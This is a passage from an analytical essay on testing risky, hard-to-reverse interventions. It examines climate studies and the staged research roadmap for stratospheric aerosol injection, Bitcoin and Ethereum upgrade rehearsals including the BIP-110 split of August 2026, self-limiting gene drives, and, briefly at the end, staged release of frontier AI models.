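| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

In most of the world, detecting a change in temperature over a single area a few hundred kilometres across would take more than 50 years, and detecting a change in rainfall would take longer.

MacMynowski and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a test could be useful within a decade, because it could rule out some bad surprises without measuring anything precisely. Ten years at 0.4 watts would be enough to say, with 90% confidence, that the temperature response to a doubling of carbon dioxide is at most 1.5°C above the estimate from the test. The margin is wide, but much of the concern about climate change is that warming could be unexpectedly strong.

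Their simulations also show which results can be scaled up. Quadrupling the dimming changed the temperature response per watt by less than 25% over two thirds of the Earth's surface, but rainfall scaled less regularly. The length of a test mattered much more than its strength. Land cools faster than the ocean, which weakens the monsoon, so a short test exaggerates the loss of rain. For each degree of global cooling, India's rainfall changed up to seven times as much in a two-year cycle as it did over the long run. A panel that bases its rainfall forecasts on volcanic eruptions could be misled in the same way. Short tests also cannot reveal slow effects, such as changes in ocean currents.

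The two sides are closer than they seem, because a test at 1 watt would be very large. In this model, sustaining it for decades would cool the planet by roughly 0.6°C. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for such a test. They make a good case that a programme well short of offsetting all warming could reveal how global temperature responds, but their own figures on regional rainfall support Robock.

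In *Relevant Climate Response Tests for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, Lenferna, Russotto and colleagues (2017) asked which tests would be relevant to a real decision. They conclude that tests for regional effects may take too long to fit any realistic plan for using SAI, and that this could make deployment hard to justify. For example, a government that wanted to use SAI to limit warming in the 2040s could not wait 55 years to learn how it affects rainfall in India.

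### When a working programme looks like a failure

Natural variation can also mislead people after deployment begins. In *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment*, Keys, Barnes and colleagues (2022) examined ten simulations of the same programme, which begins in 2035 and holds global warming at 1.5°C. The simulations differ only in small details of their starting conditions. In all ten, the programme succeeds in stopping the rise in global temperature.

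Local temperatures often kept rising after SAI began. Keys and colleagues counted a place as a "perceived failure" if it warmed by more than 0.1°C in the first ten years. Between 10% and 55% of the world's people lived in such places, depending on the simulation. In one simulation, 49% of the land warmed. In another, Beijing cooled until 2035 and then warmed, so its residents might have concluded that SAI was heating their city. Each of the largest economies had at least an even chance that many of its people would see local warming continue.

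These results come from one model and one plan for SAI, and they don't cover how people would react to a warm decade. But they imply that a rule that stopped the programme whenever a major country kept warming would often stop one that was working. Global averages are more reliable, but they are little help in judging whether SAI is harming farmers in a particular region. *Detecting sulphate aerosol geoengineering with different methods* finds that the estimated detection time is highly sensitive to how analysts filter the data. Analysts should therefore agree on the method before the programme starts, or each side will be able to choose one that supports its view.

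### Reflective's roadmap

The research organisation Reflective published its plan for testing SAI in September 2026. It promotes this research, and Reflective (2026) states its aim as to "radically accelerate" it. The plan contains 45 research activities in four phases, with the following estimates from Reflective:

| Phase | Main activity | Time | Cost | Cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
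| 0 | Models, laboratory work and volcanic records | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | Not given |
| 1 | Releases of about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2 | About 25,000 tonnes in one season | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About two thirds |
| 3 | Gradual cooling, closely monitored | Ongoing | Not given | Not given |

The first three phases together would take 10 to 22 years and cost $370 million to about $1.36 billion. Gruener calls the low ends of these ranges lower bounds, not a forecast, because they assume well-coordinated funding that starts soon.

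In Phase 1, a modified aircraft would release the gas, and a second aircraft and balloons would follow the plume for two to four weeks to measure how the particles form and grow. Reflective plans one or two releases in each of at least two field seasons. Ten tonnes is less than 2% of what the world's aircraft emit in a day. Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* lists seven processes between the release of the gas and the reflection of sunlight. Three are poorly understood: how the gas mixes in the aircraft's wake, how the plume spreads, and how new particles form. These come early, so errors in them affect everything that follows.

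Phase 2 would release about 250 tonnes a day, enough for satellites to follow the particles around the globe for months. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* compares this with the Ruang volcano, which emitted roughly 300,000 tonnes in 2024 without any measurable effect on the climate. The experiment would partly answer Robock's objection about particle growth, because later flights would release gas into air that already held more sulfate, though the cloud would still be much thinner than in a full programme. Neither experiment would test how the climate responds to SAI, so that test would have to wait for Phase 3, which is deployment.

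### Where the percentages come from

Both the 25% and the two thirds describe uncertainty about how much SAI would cool the planet per tonne, not about its harms. Reflective's *Methodology* explains that a figure for the whole decision would require knowing who decides and what evidence they would demand, which nobody has settled.

The calculation for Phase 1 appears in Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI*. It has five steps.

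1. Cooling per tonne depends on how much haze a tonne produces and how much cooling that haze causes. Reflective compared both in four climate models.
2. Treating the two as independent gives a range of 0.07 to 0.17°C for every million tonnes injected each year. (The four models themselves gave only 0.10 to 0.12°C, because their differences happened to cancel out. Reflective saw little physical reason to rely on this.)
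3. Haze per tonne accounts for 54% of the variance, and particle size accounts for 74% of that, or 40% of the total.
4. Simulations of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption suggest that fast processes cause 20% of the uncertainty about particle size, and that processes involving the larger particles cause the other 80%. Reflective assumes that the experiment would settle all of the first part and half of the second, or 60% altogether.
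5. The experiment would therefore remove 40% × 60% = 24% of the variance.

The "half" in the fourth step is a subjective estimate by Reflective's own scientists. They say it is by no means certain that the aircraft could measure the larger particles at all. If it couldn't, the cut would be 40% × 20%, or only 8%.

Removing 24% of the variance narrows the range of plausible values by only about 13% (1 − √0.76), because variance is a squared quantity. Today, a government that wanted 0.5°C of cooling would have to plan for between 2.9 and 7.1 million tonnes a year. If the middle of the range stayed where it is, Phase 1 would narrow this to between 3.1 and 6.5 million.

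Reflective estimated the effect of Phase 2 differently, by comparing two sets of simulations from the same three models. When the models simulated sulfur injection, their estimates of cooling ranged from 0.06 to 0.12°C per million tonnes. When they simulated a dimmer sun instead, which removes any disagreement about particles, the equivalent range was 0.07 to 0.09°C. The width of the range fell by two thirds, from 0.06 to 0.02°C. This figure measures width and the Phase 1 figure measures variance, so comparing them directly is misleading. If Phase 2 did cut the width by two thirds, the government would have to plan for between 3.7 and 4.8 million tonnes.

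Reflective calls two thirds an upper bound, and its first method suggests a smaller number. In that method, 46% of the variance comes from how strongly the climate responds to a given haze. If Phase 2 resolved all the other uncertainty, the range would narrow by about a third. Phase 2 might narrow it somewhat more, because it would also show where the haze spreads.

Both methods treat disagreement among models as the whole uncertainty. Reflective acknowledges that the true uncertainty is probably larger, since every model may leave out the same process. An experiment that exposed such an omission would be very valuable, but it would widen the range, so a gate that rewards narrower ranges could count it as a failure.

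### Gates and exit conditions

Stage gates separate Phase 1 from Phase 2 and Phase 2 from Phase 3. Reflective's *About the roadmap* proposes three questions for the first gate. Are projections of SAI's effects meaningfully better constrained? Do they point to a possible deployment that would reduce climate risks and improve lives? Would a larger experiment settle the important uncertainties that remain? If any answer is no, researchers must repeat work or stop. At the second gate, the questions are whether at least one deployment scenario still looks beneficial and whether the systems for monitoring, pausing or changing course are ready. Reflective wants independent stakeholders to agree on the final criteria and on how to judge them.

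The questions are sensible, but they leave a lot open to dispute. "Meaningfully better" has no numerical threshold. The search for one good scenario is also an easy test to pass, because scientists can try many injection plans and some may look good due to model errors.

The gates also depend on ratings in Reflective's Uncertainty Database, a public list of nearly two dozen open technical questions about SAI. Every remaining uncertainty must be rated low by the second gate. But the database's *Methodology* allows for questions that only a visible effect on the climate or twenty years of sustained cooling could settle. Such a question would keep the gate closed unless experts lowered its rating on weaker evidence. A government that expects to face this choice should decide beforehand which risks it would accept without a test.

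Nemet (2026), in *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, compiled a dataset of proposed SAI activities and found a ten-million-fold gap in scale between the largest proposed experiments and plans for early deployment. If early deployment means about a million tonnes a year, the largest of those experiments would release about a tenth of a tonne. Both of Reflective's experiments would fall within the gap. Nemet sees high value in working out which tests in that range would be informative, because mistakes at that scale would do less harm.

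He also warns that testing may make deployment more likely whatever the results. He proposes building exit ramps before testing starts, meaning conditions, including unacceptable risks, under which the programme must not proceed. An exit condition for Phase 1 might read: "Stop if the measured particles imply less than 0.05°C of cooling per million tonnes." A rule this precise is hard to evade, but it could force scientists to stop because of a faulty instrument. Nemet describes this as a trade-off between flexibility and resistance to pressure. One compromise would be to let an independent panel order only one repeat of the measurement.

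### Lock-in and termination shock

Lock-in would be a much greater danger in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. The second experiment needs aircraft, storage and ground facilities similar to those needed for deployment. Reflective says a decision to run it would probably mean deployment was under serious consideration. By the end of Phase 2, the programme could have spent more than a billion dollars and would have employees and suppliers with a reason to keep it going. In the beetle example, a free trial lost all its value once the chance of lock-in reached 50%.

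Supporters of testing can reply that nothing physical would force anyone to continue, since the particles would fall out and the aircraft could return to other work. In slides from a talk, Smith (2025) notes that a field experiment would not commit humanity to SAI and would physically affect nobody, though it would heighten worries about a slippery slope. This is a strong reply about physical irreversibility, but it doesn't address political irreversibility, so someone outside the programme needs to enforce the exit conditions.

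Stopping SAI becomes physically dangerous once it offsets substantial warming, because suddenly ending a large programme would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. If the world is warming by 0.2°C a decade, a programme that offsets 0.1°C offsets five years of warming, and one that offsets 0.5°C offsets twenty-five. Much of that warming would return within a few years of stopping. Phase 2 carries no such risk, because 25,000 tonnes a year would cool the planet by at most about 0.004°C, even if it continued for decades.

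Researchers disagree about how serious and how manageable a termination shock would be. Some think it could lead to global societal collapse, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026). One reason for optimism is that sulfate stays in the stratosphere for about a year, so a brief interruption would do little harm. Other countries would also have time, and a strong reason, to resume the flights. But *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* cites war, pandemics and terrorism as ways of losing control of SAI, and any of these could disable several countries at once. A planned phase-out over decades would avoid the shock, but it requires stable cooperation, which a crisis would destroy.

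Reflective's gates would not measure this risk. An early version of the database had an entry on the physical effects of an interruption. Reflective removed it because the largest uncertainties, how likely an interruption is and how long it would last, are social rather than technical. This may be reasonable for a list of technical questions, but every rating could then be low even though nobody had estimated the chance of an interruption.

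*Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* (2026) argues for including shocks in assessments of stratospheric aerosol injection. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist who reviewed the paper, objected that it neglected existing research and was concerned that it attacked a straw man. Benjamin Sanderson replied with significant revisions.

Stopping therefore becomes more dangerous as the programme grows, while evidence about regional rainfall accumulates slowly. A government that increased cooling to 0.5°C over its first decade or two would be committed long before it had the 55 years of data that the simulations suggest it would need for India. A slower increase would delay commitment but also make the effects smaller and harder to detect.

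### What experts have judged so far

Reflective's database is also a record of expert judgment. For each uncertainty, it lists a specific error, such as an unexpected amount of ozone loss, and a rating of how likely the current best estimate is to be wrong by at least that much. "Low" means up to 10%, "medium" means 10% to 50%, and "high" means more than 50%. A separate rating shows how much the error would matter to a decision. For example, Reflective rates the uncertainty about particle size as medium and its relevance to the decision as high.

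Reflective's staff and advisers drafted these ratings, then asked other researchers for comments. This was not a structured elicitation, in which each expert would first have answered alone. In SRM360's *Towards a roadmap for sunlight reflection research*, Reflective calls the scoring subjective and says it planned a more structured elicitation through 2026.

The choice of experts would also matter. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), which covers an October summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, reports that the field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years before the summit, hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. Signing a policy statement doesn't show what someone expects to happen to rainfall, but a panel recruited only from people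 who work on SAI would leave out many who think the risks are too great.

### Where outdoor testing stood in late 2026

Reflective says the field is still in Phase 0. SRM360 has identified nine outdoor activities related to reflecting sunlight, including some that never went ahead. Only a few were clearly meant to advance the technology. It lists one British-funded test as upcoming, dated 2026 to 2028. According to SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, a balloon will carry a box of mineral dust into the stratosphere, expose the dust there for up to a few weeks and bring it back without releasing any.

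Local opposition can stop even harmless tests. In 2024, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed salt water from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that the city council learned of the project from a newspaper and voted unanimously to halt it.

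Private money is arriving faster than rules for using it. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the start-up hopes to sell its technology to governments. The $75m it has raised slightly exceeds Reflective's lowest cost estimate for all of Phase 1. In *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update for a group that campaigns against the technology, Chalmin reports that funding for solar geoengineering grew almost threefold in 2025. Kushnir and three co-authors argued in December 2026, in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. Stardust makes such particles, so it would gain if governments accepted this argument.

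### What a panel could be scored on between gates

A government that followed the roadmap could ask a panel for forecasts that resolve before each gate:

| Judgment | When it would resolve |
|---|---|
| How many years of data a modelling study will find necessary to detect an effect on rainfall | Within a year of starting the study |
| The average particle size two weeks after a 10-tonne release | Phase 1 |
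| Whether the range of estimates for cooling per tonne will narrow or widen | The first gate |
| How many months satellites will be able to track the particles from 25,000 tonnes | Phase 2 |
| How far the sulfate from the next large eruption will spread in three months, given the amount emitted | After the eruption |
| Whether each phase will finish on time and within its budget | Each gate |

The eruption question is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's decision to release sulfur. If the government cancels Phase 1, the forecasts about its plume will never resolve, but an eruption will still test the experts' judgment. However, volcanic clouds differ from aircraft plumes in ways that affect particle size.

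The panel should give exact probabilities instead of ratings. A "medium" rating covers everything from 10% to 50%. If the best estimate is wrong, an expert who gave that a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 and one who gave it 50% gets 0.25, but both would have given the same rating. Ratings can still reveal overconfidence. Suppose ten questions rated "low" resolve before a gate and four of the estimates prove wrong. If each had at most a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, this would happen only about 1% of the time. The government would then have good reason to distrust the remaining "low" ratings, including those on questions that no experiment can settle.

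Phase 1 results could serve as seed questions for weighting forecasts about Phase 2, because both concern how particles grow and spread. They would be a weak basis for weighting forecasts of rainfall after ten years of SAI.

Someone other than Reflective should also decide how the questions resolve, because Reflective wants the research to advance. Particle measurements avoid this problem if the government names the instrument, the date and the method of analysis before the aircraft takes off, and publishes the raw data afterward.

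## Reversible trials: rehearsals and temporary rules in protocol upgrades

Software ought to be easier to test than the climate. Developers can practise an upgrade on a copy of a payment network, or they can write a new rule that expires after a year. A temporary rule of this kind is a reversible trial, which is a use of the real thing that is designed to end or be undone. Blockchain upgrades also succeed or fail within months, so researchers can compare what people learned beforehand with what happened.

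### How a network changes its rules

Each computer on a blockchain network, called a node, checks every new block of transactions against the rules in its own software and ignores any block that breaks them. On Bitcoin, miners run specialised machines that compete to add blocks, and earn new coins and fees for each block they add. If there are several valid versions of the ledger, a node follows the one that took the most computing work. Developers can publish software with new rules, but each node's operator decides whether to install it.

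Suppose the rules let a transaction carry up to 100 characters of text. Cutting the limit to 80 is a soft fork. Everything the new rule allows was already legal, so nodes running the old software still accept the new blocks. Raising the limit to 200 is a hard fork, because those nodes will reject any block that contains a longer text.

A soft fork can still split the network, depending on how much mining power enforces the stricter rule, as orangesurf explains in *BIP110 Monitor & Simulator*. If most miners enforce it, their chain grows fastest and the old nodes follow it automatically. If only a minority does, the old nodes stay with the majority's chain while the stricter nodes reject it, leaving two separate ledgers.

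Someone who owned a coin before a split owns one on each chain afterwards. Suppose Ana sells her coin on one chain to a stranger and buys a car with her coin on the other. To merge the ledgers, people would have to cancel one of these payments, but the stranger has already paid Ana and the dealer has handed over the car. Unless the two chains use different transaction formats, anyone can also copy Ana's signed payment to the dealer onto the other chain, which is called a replay, and the dealer may end up with both coins.

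When a group launched a spin-off called Bitcoin Gold in October 2017, some customers of the exchange Bitfinex had borrowed bitcoin to bet on a fall in its price. According to BitMEX Research's *The Bitfinex chain split tokens*, they now owed Bitcoin Gold as well. They had three days to buy it, although the new network wasn't running yet and they could apparently get the coins only on Bitfinex.

### Rehearsing on a copy

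Developers usually try an upgrade first on a test network, which runs the same software with coins that have no value. Ethereum's Pectra upgrade is an example of what such a trial can reveal. Ethereum uses validators instead of miners. Each validator puts down a deposit and votes on blocks, and a block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have backed it. A validator who votes for conflicting histories loses part of her deposit.

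On 24 February 2025, developers activated the Pectra upgrade on the Holesky test network. Pectra changed how the network records new deposits, and three widely used programs (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) had the wrong address for Holesky's deposit contract in their settings. They accepted a block that correctly configured programs rejected. Most validators ran these three programs, so most votes went to an invalid chain.

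The address was easy to correct, but the validators couldn't simply move to the right chain, because some of their new votes would have contradicted their old ones. At one point developers asked them to switch together and accept the penalties. Holesky didn't finalise blocks again until 10 March. Meanwhile, Pectra had hit a different fault on a second test network, Sepolia, which used a non-standard deposit contract. Developers built a third test network, Hoodi, and activated Pectra there on 26 March. They activated it on the main network on 7 May without comparable trouble.

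Both faults came from peculiarities of the test networks. The programs had the right address for the main network, which used the standard deposit contract, so the two breakdowns were false alarms about Pectra failing there. They were still useful because they showed how hard it would be to recover if most validators ever backed an invalid block.

Even that lesson was incomplete. Holesky's validators could accept penalties because their deposits were worthless. On the main network, the penalties would have cost them real money, and some might have preferred to defend the invalid chain. Thieves also have little reason to look for weaknesses in a test network.

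Repeating the rehearsal doesn't help with problems of this kind. Suppose an upgrade has a 15% chance of a fault that would appear on any test network and a 5% chance of one that appears only when real money is at stake, and that it can't have both. If a perfect rehearsal finds nothing, the remaining risk is 5/85, or about 6%, and ten more perfect rehearsals wouldn't change it.

### Signals before activation

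Rehearsals also can't show whether people want an upgrade. For that, developers look at what miners and investors say and do before the deadline.

In 2017, a group of Bitcoin companies and miners planned a hard fork called SegWit2x, which would have doubled the block size limit. Miners producing some 80 to 85% of blocks signalled support. From 6 October, Bitfinex let customers exchange one bitcoin for two tokens, BT1 and BT2. According to BitMEX Research, customers could redeem BT1 for a coin on the existing chain after the fork, and BT2 for a coin on the new one. BT2 traded at about 15% of the price of a bitcoin.

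It is tempting to conclude that investors thought the new coin would be worth 15% of the total. But BT2 paid nothing if there was no split, in which case BT1 became an ordinary bitcoin. If s is the chance of a split and v is the share of a bitcoin's value that the new coin would have after one, then

price of BT2 = s × v

Many pairs of beliefs give the same price:

| Chance of a split | New coin's share of the value after a split | Price of BT2 | Which coin would be worth more |
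|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 0.15 | The old one, by far |
| 50% | 30% | 0.15 | The old one |
| 25% | 60% | 0.15 | The new one |
| 20% | 75% | 0.15 | The new one, by far |

A company deciding which chain to support after a split needed to know v, the share of investors' money that would move to the new chain if the split happened. If the company was certain that the fork would go ahead, it could take the price as v, which gave 15%. If it thought the organisers might well give up, the same price could mean that v was more than half. A third token that paid one bitcoin if any split occurred would have resolved the ambiguity. Its price would have been s, the probability of a split, and dividing 0.15 by s gives v. A conditional bet, refunded if no split occurred, would have shown v without the division.

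The token price and the miners' signals do not strictly contradict each other. If traders had believed that 80% of miners would move, they might have set v at 60% and s at 25%. But a miner can signal at almost no cost and later mine whichever chain pays better, whereas a trader who buys an overpriced token loses money. The token price therefore deserved more weight as evidence about value, even though nobody could separate its two parts.

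The organisers called off the fork on 8 November, about a week before it was due, saying they had not built enough agreement. BT2 became almost worthless. Nobody learned what the new coin would have been worth, so the forecast of v never resolved. The price may also have contributed to the cancellation. Companies are less likely to prepare for a fork when the price is low, which makes the fork less likely and lowers the price further.

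### A rule with an expiry date

BIP-110 (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 110) took a different approach to an uncertain change by making its rules temporary. People had begun paying miners to store images and other files inside transactions. *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025) proposed seven rules against this, which would lapse after 52,416 blocks, or about a year. The main rule would make any continuous piece of data longer than 256 bytes invalid, except in the scripts that control how people spend coins. Most images are larger than that limit.

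Ohm gave several reasons for making the rules temporary. They were deliberately blunt so that reviewers could check them quickly, and a year would give developers time to design something better. The rules also blocked parts of the software that Bitcoin reserves for future upgrades, so a permanent version might have forced later developers to use hard forks. Ohm also treated the expiry date as a reason to ask for less support. A soft fork normally takes effect once 95% of blocks in a two-week period signal for it, but BIP-110 required only 55%, or 1,109 blocks out of 2,016.

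BIP-110's rules could take effect without 55% support. Under the usual procedure, a proposal fails if it misses its threshold by a deadline. But from block 961,632, due in early August 2026, nodes running BIP-110 would reject every block that didn't signal support. Every block they accepted would then signal support, so the rules would take effect on their chain by about 1 September, however few miners agreed.

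The expiry date was a poor argument for the lower threshold. A high threshold protects the network against a split, which would continue after the rule expired. Suppose a year-long trial is worth $10 million if everyone adopts it, and a split would cost $50 million. The trial is worth running only if the chance of a split is below 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%. If cutting the trial to a month reduced its value to $2 million but left the cost of a split unchanged, the break-even chance would fall to 2/52, or about 4%. A shorter trial can therefore need more agreement than a longer one.

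### The case for and against

Supporters mainly argued that transaction fees don't cover node operators' storage costs. Someone who puts a picture on the blockchain pays one miner once, but every node operator has to download it, and most keep it indefinitely. If nodes become expensive to run, fewer people will check the ledger for themselves, and Bitcoin will depend more on large companies.

They also argued from irreversibility. Nobody can remove data once it is in the ledger, so each year of delay adds a permanent burden, whereas a mistaken rule would expire by itself. This is a version of Kolstad's conflict over climate policy, in which acting and waiting both close off options. The argument's strength depends on the size of the burden. Jameson Lopp, a Bitcoin engineer who opposed the change, estimates in *A Layman's Guide to BIP-110* that the worst case would add 210 gigabytes a year,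 costing each operator $2 to $40 in disk space. That is little to pay for keeping the option open, but it doesn't answer supporters who objected to storing illegal images however little the storage cost.

Peter Todd, another developer, tested whether the rules would work by putting the proposal's entire text on the blockchain in a transaction that obeyed the proposed limits. He did this within hours of the announcement in *[BIP Proposal] Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (2025), for about $100 in fees. Ohm replied that the text was in 31 pieces and that the aim was to stop the most common methods, not every possible one. Todd's transaction proved that a determined person could evade the rules, but it gave no evidence of how many people would bother.

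The most serious technical objection was that owners might be unable to spend some of their coins. The first draft could have frozen existing coins, so Ohm exempted all coins that predated the rules. Greg Maxwell, a former lead contributor to Bitcoin's main software, pointed out that this didn't protect people who had signed transactions in advance without publishing them, for example to leave coins to their heirs. The coins in such a transaction look new when it reaches the network.

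Maxwell also worried about precedent. If one group could restrict a use it disliked, others would try, and each attempt would carry its own risks. Ohm answered that a network could never change if no conceivable use could be disturbed. This is partly right, because anyone could lock up a few coins in an odd way to block an upgrade. But the people with the most to lose from the rules might not have wanted to describe their security arrangements in public, so the lack of known victims was weak evidence that there were none.

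### What people could know before August

The clearest forecast came from a small prediction market on whether the chain with the most computing work would follow BIP-110 at the end of 1 September 2026. The question was well written because even people who disagreed about which chain was Bitcoin could agree on the answer. When Lopp wrote his guide in early 2026, the price implied a 98% chance of failure, but traders had exchanged only 0.22 bitcoin. By August, total trading had reached 4.6 bitcoin, and Lopp reports in *BIP-110 Post Mortem* that the odds of success had mostly stayed below 20%. The market was so small that a few people could have moved the price a long way.

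The market also covered only whether BIP-110 would fail, while an exchange had to decide whether to prepare for a split. BIP-110 could fail with or without one, so a 98% chance of failure left the chance of a split almost completely open. Orangesurf gave a more useful forecast in words, predicting that signalling would stay far below 55%, that a miner would eventually extend the minority chain, and that its supporters would then give up or change the mining method. Antoine Poinsot, a Bitcoin developer, asked why anyone would waste a couple of hundred thousand dollars' worth of work on a dying chain. Orangesurf replied that some people had committed themselves to seeing it through.

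Lopp offered to bet his own bitcoin against BIP-110 through a futures contract open to anyone, but nobody accepted. He took this as a sign that supporters didn't believe their own predictions, and noted that SegWit2x had attracted real money in 2017. Some supporters told him that gambling was immoral and that he was acting in bad faith. Others may have distrusted the contract, which he said still needed an audit. The refusal was some evidence of low confidence, but Lopp's reading of his opponents' motives deserves less weight than figures anyone can check, because he had staked his reputation on BIP-110 failing.

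Measured support for BIP-110 was lower where it cost more to show. In Lopp's count from early 2026, about 8% of the nodes he could reach were running BIP-110, but one person can run thousands of nodes on a desktop computer. Signalling by miners, which requires finding a block, peaked at about 2.5%. After the split, the BIP-110 chain had only about 0.15% of the earlier mining power.

Supporters had an explanation for the low signalling that should have warned them. Each two-week period counted separately, so miners had no reason to signal early. Supporters expected a rush near the deadline, once 30% or 40% had joined and the rest feared losing their block rewards. They pointed to 2017, when miners adopted an earlier upgrade, SegWit, shortly before a similar ultimatum from users. Lopp replies that the ultimatum never took effect, because miners had already agreed on another route.

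Both sides therefore expected few signals in the spring, so seeing few could not change anyone's mind. Their predictions differed only for the last weeks, when there was little time left to react. A better indicator would have been whether, by, say, May, any large exchange had promised to enforce the rules. The supporters' theory depended on such a promise, since miners would follow the BIP-110 chain only if they could sell its coins. Lopp says there was no evidence that many of the companies listed as backing the proposal supported it.

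### The split of August 2026

On 8 August, a miner produced block 961,632 without the required signal, and BIP-110 nodes rejected it. b10c (2026), who followed events with more than 50 nodes in *BIP-110 monitoring stream*, had been unsure beforehand whether anyone would mine the BIP-110 chain, but a small anonymous group did. By 6 p.m. New York time, that chain had two blocks and was seven behind the main chain, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026). The group stopped mining, returned the next day to add two more blocks, and stopped again. OCEAN, a small mining company, later refunded customers whose machines it had pointed at the BIP-110 chain.

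Transactions were replayed from one chain to the other, as engineers had feared. *Brainstorming* (2026), a discussion among people who monitor the network, cites an analysis of the first two BIP-110 blocks. Most of the transactions in those blocks had already appeared on the main chain and were then copied to the BIP-110 chain. A handful were copied in the other direction, and a few coins ended up with different owners on the two chains.

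The minority chain then almost stopped. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. Luke Dashjr, who wrote the original draft of BIP-110, calculates in *Draft BIP* that with 0.15% of the mining power, those blocks would take 14/0.0015 days, or about 25 years. Even Lopp, who had predicted failure, had expected them to take only about three years.

The stall also undermined the time limit, because BIP-110 measured its year in blocks. Its data rules were due to start after two adjustment periods. Difficulty can fall by at most a factor of four at each adjustment, so the second period would have lasted about six more years. The one-year trial, which supporters expected to begin in September 2026, would have begun in the late 2050s. A temporary rule's expiry should be tied to a clock that keeps running if the trial goes wrong.

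Dashjr and others relaunched the chain with a hard fork at block 961,640, which turned a one-year soft fork into a separate currency with permanently different rules. The hard fork replaced Bitcoin's mining method so that existing machines could not mine the new chain, and made the first block about four million times easier to find. That block had to contain a newspaper headline from 30 August to prove that nobody had mined it earlier.

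The relaunch is another example of what a rehearsal can miss. Its developers also ran the new mining method on a public test network, testnet4. The main chain could hardly have restarted without the one-time difficulty cut, but the cut had no effect on testnet4. A special rule there makes a block very easy to mine if more than 20 minutes have passed since the last one, and this rule set the difficulty of the first block.

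Even the result was still disputed. The day after the split, Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, suggested marking the proposal as closed. Tonoski (2026) objected that it had activated successfully and that he was still running a node and accepting payments. Dashjr maintains that his chain is Bitcoin and that almost all the miners left it by producing invalid blocks. A forecast that "BIP-110 will activate on Bitcoin" would have resolved differently depending on which of them the organiser asked.

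### What outlasts a temporary rule

The split happened about three weeks before the data limits were due to begin, so the trial did permanent harm to users before it could produce any evidence about whether the limits would discourage people from storing files. Under the usual procedure, a signalling share of 2.5% would have ended the matter in August with one ledger and no new currency.

Miners earn fees from stored data, so without a deadline they might have ignored the proposal indefinitely. Supporters could fairly argue that an ultimatum with an easy way out would not have put pressure on them. But the threat worked only if miners believed that exchanges would follow the new rules, and supporters could have checked that while they could still withdraw.

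If everyone had adopted BIP-110, it would probably have ended without technical problems. A soft fork that expires loosens the rules again, which would normally be a hard fork. But the nodes enforcing BIP-110's limits already contained the expiry date, and the other nodes had never enforced those limits. Its end would have caused nothing like the termination shock that follows a sudden end to SAI. Critics doubted that supporters would let it end. Orangesurf records their argument that code cannot bind what people do later, and that anyone who kept enforcing the limits would split off when they lapsed. Ohm had told developers in November 2025 that the community would need to replace the rules after a year or extend them, which "shouldn't be difficult".

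An expiry date still gives some protection against lock-in, because supporters of a temporary rule must organise to renew it, whereas a permanent rule stays until its opponents organise to remove it. In the terms of the beetle example, this makes it less likely that full deployment follows regardless of what the trial shows, though it still could.

Some losses would also have remained even if the trial had ended smoothly. Suppose Ana can spend a new coin at any time through a script that BIP-110 forbids, and her business partner can claim it if she hasn't done so within six months. The trial blocks her script, so her partner takes the coin in the seventh month, and she has nothing left to spend when the rule expires in the twelfth. If nobody else could have claimed the coin, the rule would only have delayed her. Ohm acknowledges both cases in the specification, calls them very unlikely, and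 advises people to move affected coins before activation.

The precedent would also have lasted, whether the trial succeeded or failed. Success would have shown that a group could restrict a use of Bitcoin with far less than 95% support. The failure may make miners less afraid of the next ultimatum, including one with a better cause.

### Self-limiting gene drives

Biologists have tried to design gene drives that expire. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so a small release could spread it through a whole species. Self-limiting drives should die out on their own. In one design, the daisy-chain drive, element C makes element B spread and B makes element A spread, but nothing makes C spread. If insects that carry C leave 10% fewer offspring than others, C's frequency falls to about an eighth of its starting level in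 20 generations (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). B then loses its advantage and becomes rarer, and later so does A.

Nobody has to agree to this ending, so it avoids the political weakness of a temporary law or software rule. But a rare genetic rearrangement could let one element copy itself, and the drive might then spread without limit. The chance of this grows with the number of insects, so a small cage is a poor place to test for it.

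The effects can also outlast the genes. Suppose a drive removes a mosquito species from one valley for three years. A fish that feeds on its larvae might die out there, or another mosquito species might take its place and keep it from coming back. Researchers can measure in cages how quickly C disappears, so a panel could forecast those results and be scored before any release. The panel would also need people who know the valley in order to forecast what will happen to the fish.

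## Releasing frontier AI models in stages

An AI company can also release a new system in stages, and the early stages are easier to reverse than a blockchain split or a gene drive. The company normally gives its own staff access to a frontier model first, then a few outside partners, and then the public through its servers. Some companies also publish the model's weights. The table orders these forms of release by how much the company can still undo.

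| Form of release | What it can reveal | What the company can undo | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Failures during long, real tasks | It can stop the model | Anything the model did or published outside the company |
| Selected partners | How the model performs in other organisations | It can end their access | What the partners learned |
| Public access through servers | Misuse and rare faults | It can switch the model off or add filters | Answers already given, abilities copied from them, and users' habits |
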